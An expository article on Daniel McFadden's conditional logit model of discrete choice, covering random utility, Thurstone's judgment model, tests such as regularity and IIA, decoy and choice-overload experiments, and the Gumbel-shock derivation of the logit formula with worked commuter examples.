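# The conditional logit model: McFadden's derivation of discrete choice from random utility, and its use for varied populations in large markets

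## Random utility: how a choice is modelled

The conditional logit model is a statistical model of how people, households or firms choose one option from a list, such as ways to get to work, brands of coffee or houses for sale. Daniel McFadden, an American economist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed it from the mid-1960s and published the full derivation in 1974. Transport planners, economists and market researchers use it to estimate how much weight people give price, time and other attributes, and to predict what they would choose if the options changed. McFadden shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics, largely for this work.

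Standard demand theory deals with quantities. When meat gets slightly more expensive, a household buys slightly less of it. But a commuter either drives to work on a given morning or does not, so she cannot respond to more expensive petrol by driving slightly less. Before the 1960s, economists mostly avoided this difficulty by working with market totals. They treated the whole market as one representative consumer and, as McFadden (2001) recalled in *Decisiones económicas*, the Spanish text of his Nobel lecture, attributed any gap between theory and data to measurement errors or consumers' mistakes. This approach fails for the choice between car and bus. If 60 per cent of commuters drive, a representative commuter who is 60 per cent driver matches no actual commuter and leaves out the differences between commuters that need explaining.

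### A commuter with two options

A choice set is the finite list of mutually exclusive options from which an agent picks exactly one. The restriction is milder than it looks, since an analyst can list "drive to the station, then train" as an option of its own, and "stay at home" as another. Take a commuter whose choice set holds only car and bus. The analyst knows that the drive takes 20 minutes and costs $5, and that the bus takes 45 minutes and costs $2. From such observed attributes the analyst builds the systematic utility of each option, written V. With weights invented for the illustration,

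V = −0.04 × minutes − 0.2 × dollars,

the car gets −1.8 and the bus −2.2.

If V were the whole story, every commuter with these times and fares would drive. Some take the bus all the same, because they like to read on the way or have a bad back. The part of an option's utility that the analyst does not observe is the shock, written ε, and the analyst treats it as random. The agent, who knows both parts, picks the option with the highest V + ε. The choice probability of option i is therefore

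P_i = Prob(V_i + ε_i is the largest) = Prob(ε_j − ε_i < V_i − V_j for every other option j).

For the commuter, P_car = Prob(ε_bus − ε_car < 0.4). She drives unless her unobserved reasons for taking the bus outweigh her unobserved reasons for driving by more than 0.4. To calculate this probability, the analyst has to assume a distribution for the shocks. If they are independent and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with standard deviation 1, their difference has standard deviation √2 and P_car is about 0.61. If the bus ride were ten minutes shorter, V_bus would rise to −1.8, equal to V_car, and the predicted share of drivers would fall to one half.

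A choice probability is also an expected share, so it can be measured. Among many commuters with the same V, about 61 in 100 should drive. McFadden (1976) pointed out in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that observed frequencies converge to the choice probabilities as the number of repetitions grows.

A random-utility model also requires that the distribution of utilities not depend on which options are available. Under this condition, adding a tram can take passengers from the bus, but it cannot make anyone like the bus more. McFadden described this in his Nobel lecture as desire preceding availability. The condition has testable consequences for choice frequencies, and people sometimes violate them.

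The normal example also assumed that the shocks were "independent and identically distributed", as the conditional logit does. Identically distributed means that the shock for the bus comes from the same distribution as the shock for the car, and so has the same spread. This is doubtful if the comfort of a bus ride varies more from person to person than the comfort of a drive. Independent means that the analyst could learn nothing about a commuter's shock for one option from her shock for another. This may be reasonable for one car and one bus, but it is much less plausible for two bus lines, since somebody who likes reading on the first will probably like reading on the second.

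### Location and scale

Utility has no natural zero and no natural unit, and both gaps affect what data on choices can show.

Adding 7 to the utility of both the car and the bus changes no commuter's choice, because only the difference between the utilities matters. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a program that fits choice models, states that a choice model therefore has no overall intercept. An analyst may give the car its own constant to capture the average effect of unlisted attributes, but then has to fix the bus's constant, usually at zero. Personal traits that add the same amount to every option's utility also drop out. For example, if higher income makes commuters equally happier whichever way they travel, it doesn't affect their choice. Income can affect the choice only if it changes the difference between the utilities, for instance by reducing how much a dollar of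 fare lowers utility.

If every utility is multiplied by ten, shocks included, the car's systematic lead becomes 4 instead of 0.4, the shocks spread ten times as widely, and again nobody changes her choice. But if V alone is doubled, the lead rises to 0.8 while the shocks stay as they were, and the share of drivers rises from 61 to about 71 per cent. The analyst can therefore infer from choices only V divided by μ, the scale of the shocks, and has to set μ by convention.

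The conditional logit uses shocks from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. *Discrete Choice Models* (Imbens and Wooldridge, 2007) gives the standard form a mean of 0.58 and a variance of 1.65. The mean does not affect choices, since it adds the same constant to every option's utility. The variance sets the scale of the coefficients, so a model with normal shocks of variance 1 will have smaller coefficients for the same behaviour, and the raw coefficients from the two models are not comparable.

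Ratios of coefficients do not depend on the unit of utility. In the example, a minute lowers utility by 0.04 and a dollar by 0.2, so the commuter would pay 20 cents to save a minute, or $12 to save an hour. The coefficients themselves cannot be compared so directly between groups. If those for one city are twice as large as those for another, its commuters may care twice as much about both time and money, or the unobserved influences on them may be half as strong. Data on choices alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences noted in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) that in the extreme case, where the shocks shrink to nothing, everybody chooses the option with the highest V, as in the old textbook model of the consumer.

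### Two readings of the shock

So far "random" has meant no more than "unknown to the analyst". Psychologists had used nearly the same mathematics with another meaning in mind.

In 1927 Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, studied how people compare things: which of two cylinders is heavier, which of two specimens of handwriting is better. The same observer, given the same pair on different occasions, does not always answer alike. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, concluded that the inner response to an object fluctuates around a most common value, and that the observer reports whichever object stands higher at that moment. He set up the scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal curve. In the simplest of his five cases, with equal spreads and no correlation between the two responses, the distance between two objects is

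S_1 − S_2 = 1.4142 × x_12,

where x_12 is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the proportion of judgments in favour of the first object. If an observer prefers specimen A to specimen B three times in four, x is 0.674 and A lies 0.95 units above B. The unit is the spread of a single response, and Thurstone noted that the origin is arbitrary. Run backwards, from distance to proportion, his equation produces the 0.61 of the commuter example. Statisticians call this the binary probit model.

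Thurstone considered two ways in which a judge's responses to two specimens could be correlated. A judge in a generous mood may rate both higher than usual, which raises the correlation. A fine specimen may also make the other look worse, which lowers it. He thought the second effect slight for complex objects such as handwriting, and on that ground accepted a correlation of zero.

In Thurstone's basic case, the randomness comes from one person's perceptions, which shift from one occasion to the next. In the other interpretation, it comes from differences between people. Each commuter has fixed tastes and would make the same choice every time, but tastes vary, and the analyst samples commuters without observing their tastes. In an essay for Access Magazine, McFadden described a tipping point in the distribution of tastes. If commuters are ranked by how much their unobserved reasons favour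 the bus, those below 0.4 drive and those above it ride. Shortening the bus trip by ten minutes moves the tipping point to zero, so the commuters between zero and 0.4 switch to the bus.

For a single choice, the two readings give the same frequencies. A commuter who draws a new pair of shocks on each of a thousand mornings will drive on about 611 of them. Among a thousand commuters who each have a permanent pair drawn from the same distribution, about 611 will drive on one morning.

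The proviso about the distribution matters for a group of judges who each decide once. Thurstone pointed out that the normal curve is part of how he defined the scale for a single observer, but for such a group it is an assumption that could be false. He thought the assumption safe if the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices". Commuters may well be split in that way, for example between people who never ride buses and people who never drive.

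We can distinguish the two readings by observing repeated choices. Suppose we observe the same commuters on two mornings. If each draws new shocks every day, about 37 per cent drive both times and nearly half change mode. If tastes are fixed, 61 per cent drive both times and nobody changes. Real commuters presumably fall in between, but much economic data cannot show where because it does not link choices made by the same person. In an example from Chambers and Echenique, an analyst may know how many customers bought Italian wine at one shop and how many bought French cheese at another without knowing whether they were the same people.

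McFadden preferred the population reading because it lets people differ while each keeps stable preferences, as economic theory assumes. That assumption is hard to reconcile with a person whose utility function changes daily. In his 1976 survey, McFadden points out that Thurstone's model is formally equivalent to one in which an experimenter draws such people, with different but stable preferences, at random and offers each a single choice. The reading also suits economists because they usually care less about why one commuter wavers than about what share of all commuters will take the bus.

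This argument rests on theory and convenience, and a single round of choices could not have shown whether the shocks are tastes or mistakes. A commuter who takes the slow bus because she enjoys reading on it is better off for having it, while one who misread the timetable is not, yet their choices look the same in the data. Anyone who uses the fitted model to measure the benefit of a new bus line is therefore assuming that the shocks are mostly tastes.

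### From Thurstone to the freeway data

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen defined a probabilistic notion of preference in 1936, but his contributions were neglected, according to the history *Probabilising the consumer*. Jacob Marschak brought Thurstone's work into economics in 1960 with *Binary Choice Constraints on Random Utility Indicators*. He replaced perceived weight or excellence with satisfaction, asked what choice probabilities would follow if people maximised partly random utilities, and named the approach random utility maximisation, as it is still called. A year earlier, the psychologist Duncan Luce had derived a simple formula for choice probabilities from an axiom about the odds between options.

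McFadden's own work on choice models began in 1965, when, according to his Nobel lecture, a Berkeley graduate student named Phoebe Cottingham asked him for help with her thesis data, which recorded how California's highway department had chosen freeway routes. She needed a model that gave a probability for each feasible route and that a computer of the day could handle. McFadden took Luce's formula and made the utility of a route depend on the attributes she had measured, which were its construction cost, its length, and the parkland and open space it would take. The coefficients then represented the officials' tastes. He wrote a program to estimate them, which was difficult at the time, and Cottingham finished her thesis in 1966 before the program worked. McFadden later analysed her data himself.

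The population reading fits this first case slightly awkwardly, because the agent was one department deciding repeatedly rather than many consumers each deciding once. The shocks must therefore represent either whatever the data left out about each route, such as local opposition, or changes of mind among the officials.

*Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, which contains the derivation, circulated at Berkeley as a working paper in November 1972 and was published in an edited volume in 1974. The formula was not new, since the economists Henri Theil and Richard Quandt had published work with multinomial logits in 1969 and 1970. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences applied the phrase "entirely new" to the derivation of the formula from an economic theory of how a population chooses. McFadden said in the lecture that, as a statistical model, it was a small and in retrospect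 obvious contribution, and that it drew more attention than its rivals because he had tied it directly to consumer theory.

The two verdicts are compatible, and the link to utility mattered in practice. Coefficients that measure how travellers value time and money can be used to predict demand for a means of transport that does not exist yet, whereas a curve fitted to the shares of car and bus only summarises those shares. McFadden later tried such a prediction for a new railway in San Francisco.

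### Conditional and multinomial logit

The model's names have long caused confusion. McFadden explained that it is called "logit" because with two options it reduces to the logistic model of biostatistics, and "conditional" because with more options it describes the distribution of demand conditional on the feasible choice set. By the time of his Nobel lecture, he had adopted the more common name, multinomial logit.

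Many statisticians keep the two names for two different set-ups. Imbens and Wooldridge separate them by the kind of data that goes in. In their conditional logit the explanatory variables are attributes of the options, such as the cost x_j of travelling by mode j, and one set of coefficients β serves for all options:

P_j = exp(x_j·β) / Σ exp(x_l·β).

In their multinomial logit the variables are traits z of the person, such as age or education, and each option has coefficients γ_j of its own, with those of one option set at zero:

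P_j = exp(z·γ_j) / Σ exp(z·γ_l).

The zero is the location convention again, because adding the same vector to every γ changes no probability.

Mathematically, the multinomial logit is a special case of the conditional logit. For each option, the analyst creates a variable that equals the person's age for that option and zero for all the others. The coefficient on "age, if car" is then the multinomial coefficient of age for the car, and the model is a conditional logit with more attributes. Analysts often put attributes of the options, such as fares and travel times, in the same model as characteristics of the person, such as age and income.

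A model based on travel times and fares can predict demand for a new tram from its timetable and fare, provided that the tram has no special appeal or drawback beyond them. A model based only on commuters' age and income cannot, because it has no coefficients for a tram that nobody has ridden.

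## Rules that choice frequencies must obey, from regularity to constant odds

An analyst can test a random-utility model before choosing a distribution for the shocks. If people's utilities do not depend on which options are available, some patterns of choice cannot occur under any distribution. The conditional logit rules out many more patterns, because it also requires the odds between any two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. Data that contradict the logit may therefore still be compatible with utility maximisation.

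### Regularity

P(i | C) denotes the share of agents who pick option i from choice set C. Regularity requires that adding options to a choice set never raises the share of an option already in it. That is, if a larger set D contains every option in C, then P(i | C) ≥ P(i | D) for each i in C.

Every random-utility model satisfies this condition. An agent who likes i best among all the options in D also likes it best among the fewer options in C, so P(i | C) is at least as large as P(i | D). For example, if 40 per cent of commuters drive in a city with buses and trams, at least 40 per cent will drive after the city scraps its trams.

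With three options, regularity is also sufficient: if the shares from every pair and from the full set obey it, some population of utility maximisers would produce exactly those shares. Call the options a, b and c, and let q(abc) be the share of people who rank a first, b second and c third. These are the people who pick b from {b, c} but abandon it when a becomes available, so

q(abc) = P(b | {b, c}) − P(b | {a, b, c}).

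Regularity guarantees that this number is not negative. The same calculation gives the shares of the other five rankings. The six shares add up to one and reproduce all the observed frequencies.

### Four or more options

The argument fails with a fourth option. Suppose half of commuters drive when the only alternative is the bus. If the city adds a tram, 40 per cent drive, and if it adds a cycle path instead, 40 per cent also drive. With both additions, 10 per cent drive. The share of drivers falls at each step, which regularity allows. The remaining shares also satisfy regularity if every other pair splits evenly, each rival gets 30 per cent when the car faces two or three of them, and the three rivals get a third each when the car is absent. Yet no population of utility maximisers behaves like this. If 10 per cent of commuters stop driving when only the tram is added, and 10 per cent when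 only the cycle path is added, then at most 20 per cent can stop when both are added, so at least 30 per cent must still drive.

Henry Block and Jacob Marschak turned this kind of reasoning into a set of inequalities in 1960. For any option i and any set A that contains it,

Σ (−1)^|B∖A| P(i | B) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over every set B that includes all of A, and |B∖A| is the number of extra options in B. Terms with an odd number of extra options therefore enter with a minus sign. In a random-utility model, the sum equals the share of agents who rank i above everything else in A and below everything outside A. In the example, with i the car and A the set of car and bus, it comes to 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.2, and no share of a population can be negative.

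The mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that the inequalities are sufficient for any finite list of options. As *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) states the theorem, choice frequencies come from a random-utility model if and only if none of these sums is negative. But checking every sum requires frequencies from every possible choice set. Ten options form 1,013 sets of two or more, and hardly any study of real consumers covers them all.

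McFadden and the economist Marcel Richter found a condition that works with whatever choice sets the analyst has observed. They circulated it from 1970 and published it two decades later. Take any finite list of choices, (i₁ from C₁), (i₂ from C₂) and so on up to (i_L from C_L), with repetitions allowed. Their axiom of revealed stochastic preference requires that

P(i₁ | C₁) + P(i₂ | C₂) + … + P(i_L | C_L) ≤ max N(R),

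where N(R) is the number of choices on the list that an agent with preference ranking R would make, and the maximum is over all rankings. The left side is the average of N(R) across the population, and an average cannot exceed the maximum.

Suppose 70 per cent of people choose car over bus, 70 per cent bus over tram and 70 per cent tram over car. No ranking can put car above bus, bus above tram and tram above car, so each person makes at most two of these three choices, and the shares can add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.1, which contradicts every random-utility model. Shares of two-thirds would be consistent with random utility, since they would arise if a third of people ranked the options car, bus, tram; a third bus, tram, car; and a third tram, car, bus.

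The axiom is sufficient as well as necessary, as McFadden explained geometrically in his 1976 survey. Each ranking corresponds to a point with one coordinate for each possible choice, equal to one if an agent with that ranking would make the choice and zero otherwise. Mixtures of rankings form a flat-faced solid with these points as its corners. If the observed shares lie outside the solid, a plane separates them from it. The plane's coefficients can be taken as whole numbers, and they give the number of times each choice is repeated in a list that breaks the axiom. Stoye (2018), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, cut the proof to one short paragraph and showed that the axiom needs changing if agents may pick several options at once.

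Such a general test requires checking many lists. McFadden thought the full test was computationally intractable for more than a few options, though checking some of the lists can still reveal a violation. According to *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023), many of the inequalities are redundant. When the analyst has data from every choice set, checking the lists in which no choice appears more than twice is enough. With incomplete data, some longer lists are necessary.

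### Different populations, same frequencies

Even data that pass every test may not be enough to determine people's preferences. McFadden's survey gives bounds for the case of three options observed only in pairs. The share of people who rank them a, b, c is at most the smallest of P(a over b), P(b over c) and P(a over c), and at least P(a over b) − P(c over b). If 80 per cent choose a over b, 70 per cent b over c and 80 per cent a over c, then between 50 and 70 per cent of people hold that ranking. With choice frequencies from the full set of three as well, the formula for q(abc) above would give the exact share.

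With four options, even complete data on choice frequencies can fit more than one distribution of rankings. The standard example comes from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. Shops in two towns sell coffee brands A, B, C and D. In the first town, half of the shoppers rank the brands A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. In the second, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. The two towns have identical sales whatever the shops stock. If the shops carry both A and B, each brand gets half the market. If they carry only one of the two, everybody buys it, and if they carry neither, C and D each get half. But when A and B both disappear, the former buyers of A switch to C in the first town and to D in the second.

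A shop that only wants to know how much C to order can ignore the difference. But a company deciding which brand to advertise to former buyers of A would need data that link purchases by the same person, for example from loyalty cards. Restrictions on preferences can also remove the ambiguity. If the options are lotteries and everyone maximises expected utility, the frequencies determine the distribution of preferences, as *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) points out. The paper extends this result to people who weigh disappointing outcomes more heavily. It also finds that under weighted expected utility, another generalisation, the frequencies determine the distribution with three prizes but not with four.

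### The decoy effect

Regularity held up in experiments for many years. In 1963 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Marschak found that people choosing among gambles obeyed it even where they violated the stronger condition of constant odds. In 1977 Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted.

Five years later, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, reported a way to break it. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets, with each option described by two numbers. One beer, the target, cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50. Its competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy, such as a beer at $1.80 with a rating of 40. The decoy is worse than the target, since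 it has the same price and a lower rating, but it is cheaper than the competitor.

Students chose the decoys only about 2 per cent of the time, yet the decoys changed their choices among the other options. In the car category, the share choosing one target rose from 44 to 66 per cent. The target's share went up in 18 of the 24 comparisons between groups. The average gain was about 9 percentage points, ranging from 2 for lotteries to 16 for television sets. Only 33 to 40 students saw each version with a decoy, so individual comparisons are noisy.

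Ninety-three of the students repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys, so their two sets of choices could be compared. The effect was much smaller, with targets taking 56 per cent of choices with the decoy and 53 per cent without it. In 109 cases a student switched between the target and the competitor, and in 63 per cent of these the student chose the target when the decoy was present. The researchers suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers. If a student's choice of the decoy counts as a loss for the target, the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

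Huber and colleagues considered several explanations. Adding a decoy beer rated 40 widens the range of quality from 20 points to 30, which could make the competitor's 20-point lead look less impressive. But a decoy rated 30 widened the range further and worked no better, so the wider range cannot fully explain the effect. People may also prefer easy comparisons. It is hard to trade quality against price but easy to see that the target is better than the decoy, so a student who wants to save effort may choose the target.

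Some violations of regularity involve no mistake. The psychologists Ruth Corbin and Anthony Marley imagined a diner who never orders the most expensive dish on the menu. If the restaurant adds an even more expensive dish, she becomes willing to order the one that used to be the most expensive, and its share of orders rises. Her preferences are sensible, but they depend on the menu, which the random-utility model does not allow.

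Decoys also cast doubt on the earlier evidence for regularity. An ordinary new product takes customers from existing ones, which can hide any boost it gives to a similar product. Huber and colleagues could see the boost because almost nobody chose the decoy. Data may therefore satisfy regularity even when people's utilities shift with the choice set.

In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that decoys work when numbers describe every attribute, but usually fail when people taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room. Most shopping involves some direct experience of this kind, so the laboratory figure of 9 points is a poor guide to a decoy's effect in a shop. It is more relevant to websites and surveys that present options as tables of scores.

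### Too much jam

In 2000 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published a result that looked more damaging. They set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams at the entrance of an upscale grocery store and gave a $1 coupon to everyone who approached. About 30 per cent of the visitors to the small display used the coupon to buy a jam, against 3 per cent of the visitors to the large one. More passers-by stopped at the large display, roughly 60 per cent against 40, but even as a share of everyone who walked past, purchases fell from about 12 per cent to 2 per cent.

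In a random-utility model, buying nothing is one of the options, so offering more jams cannot raise its share. In the experiment, that share rose from 70 to 97 per cent of those who stopped. The experiment is a loose test of regularity, however, because the researchers varied the number of jams that shoppers saw and tasted at the table, but the coupon was valid for any jam of the brand.

The finding has not held up well as a general rule. Benjamin Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in an upscale German supermarket with 504 people, about twice the original number, and found no harm from the larger display. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, then combined 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), where positive numbers mean that more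 options did harm. Published papers reported more harm than unpublished ones, which suggests some publication bias.

An average near zero could still include real effects in both directions, and the results varied more than chance would explain. In a 2003 experiment by Alexander Chernev, a larger range of chocolates had a clear negative effect on people who had not first thought about their ideal chocolate (0.72, on a scale where positive numbers mean a negative effect) and a positive effect on people who had (−0.36). Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found a significant overall effect once they took such conditions into account. Large assortments probably put off people who do not know what they want, and help or make no difference to others, which would reconcile the two meta-analyses.

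Neither average directly measures how often regularity fails. Many of the experiments recorded how satisfied people were with their choice, which a random-utility model of choice doesn't cover. If extra options leave purchases unchanged or increase them, the result is consistent with regularity. Regularity remains a reasonable working assumption for familiar products and buyers with settled tastes. It is least safe when a seller has designed the list of options to steer people, or when buyers form their preferences while looking at it.

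### Constant odds

Independence from irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, is a much stronger condition, and Duncan Luce made it the basis of his 1959 theory. It requires the odds between two options to be the same whatever else is on offer:

P(i | C) / P(j | C) = P(i | {i, j}) / P(j | {i, j})

for every choice set C that contains both i and j. If three people drive for every two who take the bus when those are the only options, the ratio must still be three to two after a tram opens.

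Utility maximisation does not imply IIA. Suppose half the commuters in a town rank car, bus and tram in that order, and the other half rank them in reverse. Without a tram, car and bus get 50 per cent each. When the tram opens, all the bus passengers switch to it and all the drivers keep driving, so the odds of car to bus go from even to infinite. IIA fails even though everyone's preferences are fixed and neither car nor bus has gained share.

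If IIA does hold and all probabilities are positive, the choice probabilities must have a simple form. Pick any option r as a benchmark and give every option i a weight equal to its odds against the benchmark,

w_i = P(i | {i, r}) / P(r | {i, r}), with w_r = 1.

Now take a choice set C that contains r. By IIA the odds of i against r are the same in C as in the pair, so P(i | C) = w_i P(r | C). The probabilities in C add up to one, which means that P(r | C) Σ w_j = 1, and hence P(r | C) = 1 / Σ w_j. Substituting this into the previous equation gives Luce's ratio formula:

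P(i | C) = w_i / Σ w_j,

where the sum covers all the options in C. If C does not contain the benchmark, add r to it and apply the formula. IIA ensures that removing r again leaves the odds among the other options as they were, so the formula holds there too. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing, and the choice of benchmark is therefore harmless.

Suppose the bus, as the benchmark, has a weight of 1, the car 1.5 and the tram 1. Before the tram opens, the car has 60 per cent of passengers and the bus 40. With all three available, the car gets 1.5/3.5, or 43 per cent, and the bus and the tram get 29 per cent each. The car and the bus each lose two-sevenths of their passengers, because under the formula a new option always draws from the existing ones in proportion to their shares. Marketing researchers used this rule in the 1970s to forecast sales of new packaged goods.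 The rule fails most obviously for near-duplicates, such as two buses that differ only in colour.

The formula implies regularity, because adding an option increases the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged. It also needs far fewer numbers than a general random-utility model. With ten options, the general model can assign a separate population share to each of more than 3.6 million possible rankings, whereas Luce's formula needs only nine weights besides the benchmark's.

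An analyst can check IIA using only choices between pairs, because IIA requires the odds to multiply. If travelers choose car over bus at odds of three to two and split evenly between bus and tram, they must choose car over tram at odds of three to two. Precise tests need a lot of data, though. If 5 people in a sample of 100 choose the tram over the car, sampling error alone leaves the true odds uncertain by a factor of nearly two and a half in either direction.

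### McFadden's axioms

Luce's formula gives each option its own weight but does not specify where the weights come from. In *Conditional Logit Analysis*, McFadden connected them to observed attributes, starting from three axioms about choice probabilities. The first, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), gives the ratio formula.

The second is positivity, which means that every option in the choice set has some chance of being chosen, however small. Without it, the odds could involve division by zero, and their logarithms might not exist. Positivity seems harmless on its own, since no finite sample can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one, but combined with IIA it can lead to wrong predictions about decoys. Suppose that people choose the target beer over the decoy 99 times in 100 and are evenly split between the target and its competitor. The model then predicts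 that they will also choose the competitor over the decoy 99 times in 100, but many people who buy on price would take the $1.80 decoy over the $2.60 competitor. Luce avoided the problem by excluding such inferior options from the choice set.

McFadden called the third axiom "irrelevance of alternative set effect". Let x and z be the attributes of two options, and consider the logarithm of the odds between them. The axiom requires this to be a difference between two values of the same function:

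ln [P(x | {x, z}) / P(z | {x, z})] = v(x) − v(z).

In the lecture notes *Conditional Logit Models*, Heckman (2023) describes this as equivalent to assuming that the benchmark is irrelevant. An option x has the same value v(x) whichever option it is compared with.

If the same benchmark could appear in every choice set, IIA alone would imply this result, because the odds of x against z would equal the odds of x against the benchmark divided by the odds of z against the benchmark. The third axiom matters when choice sets have no alternatives in common. California's highway department never had to choose between a route through one city and a route through another, so IIA could not link the two decisions. The third axiom puts all the routes on one scale, so the analyst can estimate a single set of tastes from many separate projects.

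Taking exponentials of both sides shows that the weights in Luce's formula are w = exp(v), up to a common factor. The exponential adds no restriction here, since any positive number is the exponential of some other number. What remains is to decide how v depends on the attributes. McFadden made it linear in unknown coefficients, v(x) = x'β, where x'β stands for the sum of each attribute multiplied by its coefficient. The result is the conditional logit:

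P(i | C) = exp(x_i'β) / Σ exp(x_j'β).

With the earlier coefficients, the commuter's car and bus have values of −1.8 and −2.2. The odds of car to bus are exp(0.4), or about 1.49 to 1, so the probability of driving is 0.60. A new tram that takes 30 minutes and costs $3 would have a value of −1.8, the same as the car's. The formula then predicts 37 per cent each for car and tram and 25 per cent for the bus. The odds of car to bus are still 1.49 to 1.

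The three axioms do not justify the assumption that v is linear in minutes. Under this assumption, ten extra minutes multiply an option's odds by exp(−0.4), or 0.67, whether the trip used to take 20 minutes or 90, and a ten-minute delay on every mode leaves all the shares unchanged. An analyst who doubts this can replace minutes with their logarithm or add a squared term, since the formula needs v to be linear only in the coefficients.

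This derivation uses restrictions on choice probabilities and a functional form for v, but no random shocks, so it would also hold for people who do not maximise anything. A commuter could give each mode a number of lottery tickets proportional to exp(v) and draw one every morning, and her choices would satisfy all three axioms exactly. However, Block and Marschak proved that some random-utility model also reproduces any set of probabilities with Luce's form. We therefore cannot tell from choice frequencies alone whether the commuter is drawing tickets or picking her best option under Gumbel shocks.

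## How extreme-value shocks produce the logit formula

If the shocks are independent and identically distributed with a Gumbel distribution, the logit formula follows from utility maximisation by a short calculus argument. It is harder to prove the converse, that no other distribution of independent and identically distributed shocks gives the formula.

### The Gumbel distribution

A shock with the standard Gumbel distribution is no larger than ε with probability

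F(ε) = exp(−exp(−ε)).

Differentiating gives the density

f(ε) = exp(−ε) · exp(−exp(−ε)).

The density peaks at zero and falls much faster on the left than on the right. About 5 per cent of shocks exceed 3, but only about two in a billion are below −3. The exact values of the mean and variance given earlier are Euler's constant (about 0.577) and π²/6 (about 1.645). Replacing ε with ε/μ in F gives the shocks scale μ and changes their standard deviation from 1.28 to 1.28μ. Some texts, including Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model*, use μ for the reciprocal of this scale, so a larger μ means less spread.

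Psychologists used to call this distribution the double exponential, a name other writers give to a different, symmetric distribution. Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, points out that McFadden mistakenly called it the Weibull.

### Solving the integral

Suppose that the shock of option i has the value t. Option i then beats option j if ε_j is below t + V_i − V_j, which happens with probability F(t + V_i − V_j). Because the shocks are independent, the probability that i beats all its rivals is the product of these terms. Averaging over the possible values of t gives

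P_i = ∫ f(t) · Π F(t + V_i − V_j) dt,

where the product runs over every j other than i.

So far the argument works for any independent, identically distributed shocks that have a density. With normal shocks and three or more options, it generally stops here, and a computer has to evaluate the integral. With Gumbel shocks, each term in the product is

F(t + V_i − V_j) = exp(−exp(−t) · exp(V_j − V_i)).

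Multiplying exponentials adds up their exponents. The density f(t) also contains a factor exp(−exp(−t)), which is what the term for j = i would be, since V_i − V_i is zero. The sum therefore covers all the options, i included:

P_i = ∫ exp(−t) · exp(−S exp(−t)) dt, with S = Σ exp(V_j − V_i).

Now substitute y = exp(−t), so that dy = −exp(−t) dt. As t goes from minus infinity to infinity, y goes from infinity down to zero, and reversing the limits removes the minus sign:

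P_i = ∫ exp(−Sy) dy = 1/S,

where y runs from zero to infinity. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(V_i) gives the conditional logit:

P_i = exp(V_i) / Σ exp(V_j).

### The best rival

Bierlaire gives a shorter proof, which turns a choice among many options into a choice between two. To beat all its rivals, an option only has to beat the best of them. The best of a group has a utility of at most u if every member does, so

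Prob(best ≤ u) = Π exp(−exp(−(u − V_j))) = exp(−exp(−u) · Σ exp(V_j)).

If we write L for the log-sum, ln Σ exp(V_j), the right-hand side becomes exp(−exp(−(u − L))). This is a Gumbel distribution with the same spread, shifted right by L. The group therefore behaves like a single option with systematic utility L. Bierlaire stresses that this property requires every shock to have the same scale.

It remains to find the probability that one option beats another. The integral above, with two options and d = V_i − V_j, gives

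Prob(ε_j − ε_i < d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

This is the logistic distribution, a symmetric bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal. Replacing V_j with the log-sum of all the rivals gives the conditional logit again.

The expected utility of the best option is L + 0.577, where L is the log-sum of the full choice set and 0.577 is the mean of a standard Gumbel variable. Economists use changes in L to measure how much people gain or lose when their options change.

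### A worked example

Suppose car, tram and bus have systematic utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. The car's share is 7.389/11.107, or 0.665, the tram's is 0.245 and the bus's is 0.090. The log-sum is ln 11.107, or 2.41, which exceeds the car's systematic utility of 2 because a commuter with strong unobserved reasons for taking the tram or the bus can act on them.

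The shorter proof gives the same answer. The tram and the bus together have a log-sum of ln 3.718, or 1.31, so the car's utility exceeds that of the better alternative by 0.69 on average. The probability of choosing the car is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−0.69)), or 0.665.

If the shocks have scale μ, the analyst divides each V by μ before taking exponentials, then multiplies the logarithm of their sum by μ to return to the original units. Halving or doubling the scale changes the example as follows.

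| Scale of the shocks | Car | Tram | Bus | Log-sum in units of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 2.07 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 2.41 |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 3.36 |

As the scale shrinks towards zero, the log-sum falls to 2. As it grows without limit, each mode's share approaches one third.

Gumbel shocks have another, less familiar consequence. If we stop the integral at the point where the utility of option i reaches u, it gives the probability that i is the best option and yields at most u:

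P_i · exp(−exp(−(u − L))).

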